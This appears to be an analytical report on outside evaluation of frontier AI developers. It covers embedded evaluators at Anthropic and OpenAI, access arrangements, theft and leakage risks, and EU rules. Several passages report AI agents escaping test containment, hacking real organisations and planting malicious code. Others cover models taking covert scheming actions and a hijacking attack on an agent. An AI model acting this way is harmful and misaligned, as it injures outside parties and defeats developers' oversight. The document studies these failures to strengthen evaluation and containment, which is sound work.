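On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. For now Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. If several developers paid into a fund that somebody else distributed, no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing a particular company.

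More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the same day asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions were that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them in any way that depends on their findings.

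A fixed fee would meet the condition about payment. The condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI and therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developers. But Accenture is large enough to afford losing one client, unlike a small non-profit that depends on a single developer's fees.

METR avoids the problem of fees by accepting no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A ban on payments does not prevent such ties, which are common in a small field where people often move between companies and non-profits.

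METR also received much better terms than Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

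Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that the design could leak through evaluators who also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when an important question depends on it. METR has to keep the team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

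Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, apart from redactions they can dispute in public. METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

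An organisation that Anthropic doesn't yet know well therefore has the least freedom to publish. This protects Anthropic from careless newcomers, but it also means an evaluator must build a good relationship with the company before criticising it freely.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, a comparison it admits is imperfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who have decades of established practice to follow. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face investigators had trouble keeping up with the records of a single incident.

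Another difference matters more for premise 5. A regulator sends examiners into a bank without needing the bank's consent, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations have different tasks and publication rights. The table lists these alongside Anthropic's arrangements.

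| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | The level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, without a veto; it can publicly dispute redactions |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Less than METR; the partnership is at an early stage |
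| **METR at OpenAI** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
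| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Training runs, which it helps to monitor and debug | General lessons; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will send six people for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with the 18 that the three Hugging Face investigators spent on site. The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what Apollo can use, including code, datasets, records of training runs with the rewards the model received, and checkpoints it can question directly.

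That is far more than METR had for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when it worked mainly through an API and could read the model's raw reasoning and test a version without safeguards. A training record could show, for example, that a model received a high reward for hiding a mistake, which testers could not establish by questioning the finished model.

But Apollo can check only the agreed claims, on particular models and for particular periods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. An evaluator who starts from a list of claims is well placed to find a false one, but less likely to find a danger that neither side thought to mention. METR has more freedom here because it can set its own priorities within the one training run.

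### Employee-like access

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. The engagements are short, and none covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had wanted a broader survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

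Much of the criticism concerns evaluators' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She argued that employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

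Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

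Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for proof in the monitoring records it is allowed to see. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and OpenAI would learn from the request that somebody had talked. An engineer who foresaw this might not tell Apollo.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

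The critics are right about the promise, since the restrictions they describe come largely from the announcements themselves and OpenAI did not deny them. An employee can normally ask any colleague a question without a company representative approving the conversation. OpenAI's reply about depth is also fair, because access to checkpoints, training data and reward records is valuable for studying a model. It is a poor way to study a company, though, and Anthropic's terms with METR are clearly better for that.

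The arrangements also differ in how closely they tie the evaluator to the developer. Goodfire studies the internals of models, and OpenAI's researchers will use its results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. Work of this kind may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about them.

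### The dismissals

The dispute was sharper because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the investigators. According to thezvi, the three were ostensibly dismissed for inappropriately sharing information during a safety collaboration with outsiders.

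The three researchers say that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to, and that the company is retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week. He had asked colleagues why the auditors still had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

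People who have lost their jobs may have a grievance, and a company is entitled to act against employees who leak secrets. The public evidence doesn't settle whether these three did. Either way, other employees who don't know exactly which kind of sharing led to the dismissals may feel safer telling the evaluators less. The last of the four questions, about what happens to someone whose findings are unwelcome, therefore applies to a company's staff as well as to outside testers, who depend on them for information.

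Among the larger developers, OpenAI and Anthropic are still unusually willing to let outsiders test their models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. The index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

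The second half of premise 5 is that somebody acts on the findings. The best-documented cases involve security holes. In July 2025 a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. At first the team thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits such work with practical improvements in security.

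OpenAI also told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every flaw they found in the summer of 2026 that affected its working safeguards. The two groups said they had not verified the repairs. To do that, they would need access again after the engagement.

Misbehaviour is harder to fix than a security hole. When Apollo and OpenAI tested for scheming in 2025, they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained special versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that rare but serious failures remained. The models may also have improved partly because they had become better at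 recognising tests. The training is a possible remedy, but the study doesn't show that OpenAI changed the versions its customers used.

An evaluator may also be unwilling to give a verdict. In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. Anthropic released the model anyway. Neither company broke a rule, because a selected evaluator's opinion is not a condition of release.

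All these testers worked with the developer's agreement. The evidence about people the developer did not choose comes mostly from public criticism. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it to everyone, and Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden restriction visible about a day after people objected. OpenAI's researchers began studying emergent misalignment within four months of its discovery. The outside critics and researchers in these cases had an advantage over most embedded evaluators because they needed no approval to publish.

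Publicity works best when a fault is easy to understand and embarrassing to the company, as GPT-4o's flattery was. A small difference in answer quality, which takes many careful measurements to establish, is less newsworthy. The company might fix it quietly or leave it alone.

Outsiders can also get a government to act, though not always in the way they want. The Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 led to an order that made the model unavailable to everyone, including the people studying it, for nearly three weeks. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

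Developers sometimes change their systems because of outside findings, sometimes quickly. How often they do so is unknown, because most of the evidence comes from companies describing flaws they fixed, and they have little reason to describe reports they ignored. Five repairs would be an excellent record if a company had received six reports, but a poor one if it had received 500. A flaw-reporting system could show how often reports lead to repairs if it published the date of each report and each repair, and if somebody other than the developer repeated the original test after the repair.

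## The dangers of wide access, and ways to arrange it

Premise 6 is that the gain from wide testing exceeds the danger. Adding testers makes both discoveries and accidents more likely. If each of 300 testers has a 1 per cent chance of having their login stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one login is stolen is 95 per cent. The harm depends on what the login gives access to. A developer can close an account on a monitored API in minutes but can't take back a copy of the weights.

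### Misuse and marginal risk

Criminals already use commercial models. In a case Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, an attacker used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate reconnaissance, password theft and break-ins, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite the case as an example of what can go wrong. They wrote for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. But Anthropic was selling Claude Code to the public, so denying scientists access to its newest models would not have stopped this attacker.

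Marginal risk is the danger that a decision adds to what people can do anyway:

marginal risk = (expected harm with the new access) − (expected harm without it)

Suppose attackers using public models succeed in 10 per cent of their attempts, and would succeed in 14 per cent with a frontier model that had no safeguards. Giving them that model would raise their success rate by four percentage points, not 14. If open-weight models match that model six months later, it would then give attackers almost no added advantage.

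The gap in ability between closed and open models keeps changing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, says that in early 2025 OpenAI announced a closed model and DeepSeek an open one of comparable ability. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic had moved well ahead, and then an update to DeepSeek's model brought it close again. Access to a closed model is therefore most dangerous soon after its release, before open models catch up. Outside testing is also most useful then.

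European rules already use this reasoning. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to protect their most advanced models from theft, but exempts any model less capable than one whose weights people can already download.

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can mislead. Suppose each new model adds 5 per cent to the harm attackers can do, and each developer points to the previous model to show how little its own adds. After ten releases, the harm has risen by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single release looked alarming. The comparison also has to cover the relevant ability, because an open model that matches a closed one on average may still be much worse at hacking.

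The danger of giving testers access depends most on whether they get the public version of a model or the version without safeguards. Giving a hundred university groups the public version of Fable 5 with a few extra features would add little danger, because anyone with a payment card can already use the public version. Giving them Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, would add much more. Most of the studies that supporters of wide access have in mind, such as how a chatbot treats teenagers, need only the public version. People who measure dangerous abilities need the version without safeguards, but there are far fewer of them to vet.

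### Leaked questions and false alarms

Every question that a tester sends through an API reaches the developer, and the test loses its value if the developer then trains on those questions. Suppose a model could answer half of a set of 200 questions without having seen any of them, but 40 have leaked into its training data and it has learned their answers. It will get those 40 right and half of the other 160, so it will score 60 per cent instead of 50. The tester would think the model was better than it is and have no obvious reason to doubt the score.

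The EU code forbids developers from training on evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. It also mentions canary strings, unique pieces of text that testers put in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of the training data. A canary string doesn't help if somebody has copied the questions without it, or paraphrased them as in the Olmo 3 study. Testers can also keep some questions back and check whether the model does worse on those. Having many small groups helps, because a leak from one group spoils only that group's test.

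False alarms take up staff time. If a developer receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 50 describe real faults, and each report takes half a day to check, the checking takes 500 working days. That is roughly the work of two full-time employees, or ten days for each real fault. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford this, but a small developer might not. A standard format for flaw reports would shift some of the work to the testers.

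A disputed warning does more harm when somebody acts on it, as the US government did after the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. Better access might have helped in that case, because other researchers could have quickly checked Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same.

### Theft, and the RUSI framework

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a model it was still developing, to approved outside researchers. The full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could copy it. Meta had chosen who received the model but could not control what happened to their copies. This is the clearest case of a developer losing control of a model by giving researchers access, and it is a good reason to have researchers work with the weights where they are stored instead of sending them copies.

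Thieves can also imitate a model without seeing its weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated requests to distil its models. Those requests would have gone through OpenAI's API, so denying researchers access would not have prevented them. Employees can also steal trade secrets. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's supercomputers for training AI.

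Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, partly in three workshops in late 2025, and rated different kinds of access to closed models on eight risks: theft of the model, theft of the knowledge needed to rebuild it, tampering, jailbreaks, real-world attacks, accidental leaks, stolen logins, and access that continues after it should have ended. Sending requests and reading answers was rated "high" only for jailbreaks. Reading the model's internals was rated high for theft and accidental leaks. Changing the internals, which includes fine-tuning, was rated high for tampering, jailbreaks, real-world attacks and lingering access, and was the riskiest kind of access overall.

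The ratings are expert judgements, and the task force calls them indicative. The fine-tuning rating probably overstates the danger of a well-designed service. Hurel and colleagues define tampering as a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model, but a scientist who fine-tunes her own copy on the developer's servers changes only that copy. The remaining danger is that she, or someone with her login, removes the copy's refusals and uses it to do harm.

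The task force makes recommendations in three areas:

- **Shared terms.** Developers, evaluators and governments should agree on names for levels of access, perhaps AL1 to AL3, and on which tests need which level.
- **Secure practice.** Evaluators should ask only for the access their test needs. Developers should use measures such as logins that expire automatically, machines from which nobody can export files, and isolated copies for fine-tuning. Both sides should agree beforehand on what to do about a breach or a dangerous discovery.
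- **Learning from incidents.** Companies should share information about access-related incidents, and the people who maintain the risk ratings should revise them as evidence comes in.

Hurel and colleagues also want testers to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours when they discover a dangerous ability, and developers to offer a safe harbour for good-faith research. These are sensible ways to reduce risk, but they don't settle how many people should have access. The task force deliberately left the meaning of "sufficient" access open. Google supported the project financially and has an interest in the answer.

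### Tests that harm outsiders

The RUSI framework mainly covers people who abuse their access or make mistakes. It mentions models that misbehave on their own but mostly doesn't cover them. Two months after the framework came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

Anthropic then checked whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. It found that several Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed, and had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, one of the models placed malicious code in a software repository and also made an unauthorised attempt to get at money. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of these intrusions.

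Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that a test environment at Meta also accidentally gave models access to real systems. Google has also reported an autonomous hacking incident, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The agents from Britain's AI Security Institute that acted against real people and organisations must also have had some outside access.

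Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose, because a real attacker has it and a test without it may understate what the model can do. But mistakes in these more realistic tests can affect people who never agreed to take part.

This danger could grow with the number of testers. Suppose containment fails in one run out of 10,000. A company that carries out 50,000 runs should expect five failures. A hundred university groups with 1,000 runs each should expect ten, or a hundred if their containment fails ten times as often. These numbers are invented, but organisations with far more money than a university department have already lost control of their tests.

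An API doesn't remove the problem. The model runs on the developer's computers, but an agent's commands run on whatever machine the tester has connected to it. The tester therefore decides what the agent can reach, and may get this wrong.

The danger depends on the kind of test. A psychologist who sends a chatbot ten thousand messages and reads the replies, or a linguist who studies token probabilities, gives the model no means of attacking anybody. The danger arises when testers give a capable agent tools and a difficult goal, and it is worst when they also switch off the agent's safeguards and ask it to hack. An access programme could admit hundreds of groups for tests of the first kind and require proof of good containment for the second.

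### The containment letter and small laboratories

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about these failures. It addresses organisations that develop, deploy or test models, so it would cover a university that tests them. The signatories want all these organisations to adopt very reliable containment now and, at first, to "default to air gapping" any model capable of hacking. An air gap completely separates a computer from outside networks.

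They also ask for an international body that would write standards for less drastic forms of containment, so that models could use the internet safely. Organisations would have to report serious containment failures to this body, which would eventually publish the reports. The letter has no legal force. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with the signatories Hinton and Bengio, did not sign it and sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, CNA reported. His view gives reason to doubt that the incidents show an existential danger, but better engineering would still be needed.

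For a laboratory with few resources, an air gap is hardest to achieve with closed models, which are the ones it most wants to test. It can run an open-weight model on a disconnected computer if it can afford the hardware, but it can reach a closed model only over the internet. Taken literally, the letter's first recommendation would rule out testing a closed model's hacking ability through an API, and even selling access to such a model online. Laboratories would need the detailed standards to know what the signatories would accept.

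A practical compromise is to isolate the machine the agent acts on. A small program passes text between the API and that machine, which has no other connection. The agent can then attack a simulated company on the machine but can't send anything to a real one, unless it finds a flaw in that program.

Some of these precautions would cost little. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, told Australia's national broadcaster that basic measures such as isolating the test environment and giving systems fewer permissions could have prevented some of the breaches, as Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reported. He also compared the proposed registry with the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. Small laboratories would gain most from the registry, since they lack the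 resources to discover every mistake themselves.

Supervision costs more. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI wants its monitoring to alert safety staff within 30 minutes when its most capable unreleased models behave in worrying ways. If three researchers start a test at 8 p.m. and next check it at 9 a.m., an escaped agent could go unnoticed for up to 13 hours. They could run dangerous tests only while somebody is watching, and have the machine shut down automatically if the agent attempts an unexpected connection. Otherwise, they would do better to use a test environment that a larger institution has built and checked.

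### Six ways to arrange access

Which of these dangers matter depends on where the model runs and who has access to it. The table compares six ways to arrange access. Several exist only in part or as proposals, so the entries are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Depth | Breadth | Delay | Main danger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research API with vetting** | Answers, token probabilities, fine-tuning | Hundreds of groups | Days or weeks after release | Misuse and stolen logins, though the developer can cut access | Moderate: vetting, computing, keeping old versions |
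| **National facility** | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Approved researchers, mostly from one country | Often months of negotiation | Thieves would have one valuable target | High: staff, machines, security |
| **Secure enclave** | Up to full access to weights and activations | A few teams at a time | Weeks or months to set up | Leaks of trade secrets | High for each team |
| **Release of older weights** | Full | Anyone with the hardware | A year or more | Nobody can recall the weights | Low for the developer, high for users of large models |
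| **Remote access to the internals of open-weight models** | Reading and changing activations | Many academic groups | The lag of open models behind closed ones | Little added, since the weights are already public | Moderate, and shared among users |
| **Legal duty (the EU code)** | The least restricted version; sometimes internals | Qualified evaluators whom the developer accepts | After release for most; before release for a few | Depends on how the developer provides access | Compliance work for developers, enforcement for the regulator |

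A research API is the form of wide access that best fits premise 6. The developer keeps the weights, sees how people use the model and can cut off their access. It can give most groups the ordinary model and a smaller number the version without safeguards. Its weakness is that the developer also decides whom to admit, unless an outside body vets applicants.

A national facility could vet researchers and negotiate with companies on their behalf, but it may have to wait a long time for access itself. Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May 2026. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only in September, after months of argument over the terms, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). White House restrictions on foreign access made the negotiations harder. A facility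 outside the United States would face the same problem with any American model. It could still be useful without the newest weights, for example by lending small laboratories a well-isolated place to run agents.

A secure enclave is protected hardware where researchers can work with a model but can't copy it. It protects the model partly by limiting how much data can leave. A model with 500 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. If the enclave lets out 10 megabytes of results a day, smuggling out the weights would take 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Researchers could still learn trade secrets about the model's design, and somebody has to check their results before release. These drawbacks probably limit enclaves to a few teams whose questions require access to the model's internals.

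Releasing older weights gives the deepest access to the most people, and it would preserve models that earlier results depend on. By the time OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, attackers will have had better open-weight models for some time, so publishing its weights would probably add little danger, though it might reveal trade secrets that OpenAI still uses. But the decision would be permanent. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that nobody can contain a model after its release and that others can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Researchers also can't use old weights to study faults that appear only in new models.

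The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and gives researchers remote access to the models' internals. A researcher sends a program that reads or changes a model's activations and gets the results back. This lets groups study large open models even if they lack the computing power to run them, as many do, but it doesn't provide access to closed models.

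### The European duty

The EU code comes closest to making access a duty. It is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while other developers must show this in another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the people who led its drafting assumed it would bind about 5 to 15 developers.

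Two parts of it concern outside testers. Measure 3.5 covers models already on the market, and Appendix 3.5 covers the assessment a developer must complete before release.

| | After release (Measure 3.5) | Before release (Appendix 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | Independent evaluators who meet criteria that the developer publishes | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good security, who agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see |
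| **Access to the model** | Free use of the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, including raw reasoning where available | The version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, activations, gradients, token scores and raw reasoning |
| **Time and support** | Not specified | Relevant training data and earlier results, computing power and engineering help; at least 20 business days for most tests |
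| **Publication** | The developer can't delay findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases | The appendix sets no time limit |
| **Exceptions** | The model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment | The same, or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator |

Measure 3.5 would give outsiders a version without safeguards, which ordinary customers never get, and free use, which would help poorer groups. The developer also promises not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data and not creating serious risks to the public. This safe harbour comes with a deadline for publication.

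But the developer still picks the evaluators. The code counts them as independent if they don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management and the developer doesn't control their conclusions. It calls for an "adequate number" of evaluators but doesn't specify how many that is. Its suggested signs of competence for an evaluation team are a doctorate, peer-reviewed publications or three years of relevant work. Many university groups could meet that standard.

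The duty is also limited to serious, large-scale risks. Four always qualify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer has to consider others, including risks to public mental health, but may conclude that they don't qualify. The duty might not apply to minor updates either. OpenAI thought the flattering version of GPT-4o differed only slightly from its predecessor, and might well have treated it as no riskier.

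Evidence that anyone has used these provisions is thin. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will no longer be available by then. On 29 August the EU's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them covered independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. The requests show that the regulator is checking whether developers meet the duty, but not that any researcher has gained access through it.

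The rules on who qualifies as an evaluator were still unfinished that summer. In June the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The office also has few people to enforce the rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. A programme that trained more university groups to evaluate models would therefore help the regulator too.

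The AI Act also gives the Commission a stronger power to evaluate a model itself, and to appoint independent experts to do so, if a developer's answers are inadequate. Those experts would be independent in the stricter sense, but the power is meant for investigating particular cases rather than running a standing scientific programme. A company can presumably also avoid the European rules by keeping a model out of Europe.

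### Repeating a fine-tuning experiment

Suppose a university group wants to find out whether GPT-6 Astra shows emergent misalignment. It would repeat Betley's experiment by training one copy of Astra on insecure code and another on secure code, then asking both about other subjects. The group would need permission to fine-tune Astra (an AL2 item), a base version that stays the same during the study, and enough money for both training runs, but it wouldn't need to see the weights.

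OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service is closed to new customers, so the group can't pay for access. If OpenAI published the weights of its older models, the group could repeat the original experiment on GPT-4o but not on Astra. The National Deep Inference Fabric would let the group study the internals of an open model that shows the effect. That might explain the mechanism, but it wouldn't show whether Astra shares it.

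The EU code would be of limited help to the group. Measure 3.5 would entitle accepted evaluators to use Astra with the fewest safeguards, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning. The rules for tests before release list fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's abilities. To rely on those rules, the group would have to become one of OpenAI's chosen evaluators and fit its experiment into the assessment of a new model.

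A secure enclave would work if OpenAI agreed to provide one, but it would be an expensive way to run an experiment that doesn't require access to the model's internals. A second university would have to arrange the same access to check the result.

A research API with vetting suits the experiment best. The group would upload both training sets, OpenAI would train the two copies on its own servers, and only the group could send questions to the copies. An automatic filter might reject the insecure code as harmful training data, so the vetting would have to include an exemption for it. Because the questions have nothing to do with hacking, OpenAI could leave its output filters on and record how often they blocked an answer. The copies would need no tools or internet connection, so they could produce alarming answers but couldn't carry out attacks. If OpenAI kept the copies for a year or two,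 a second group could test them with its own questions without retraining them.
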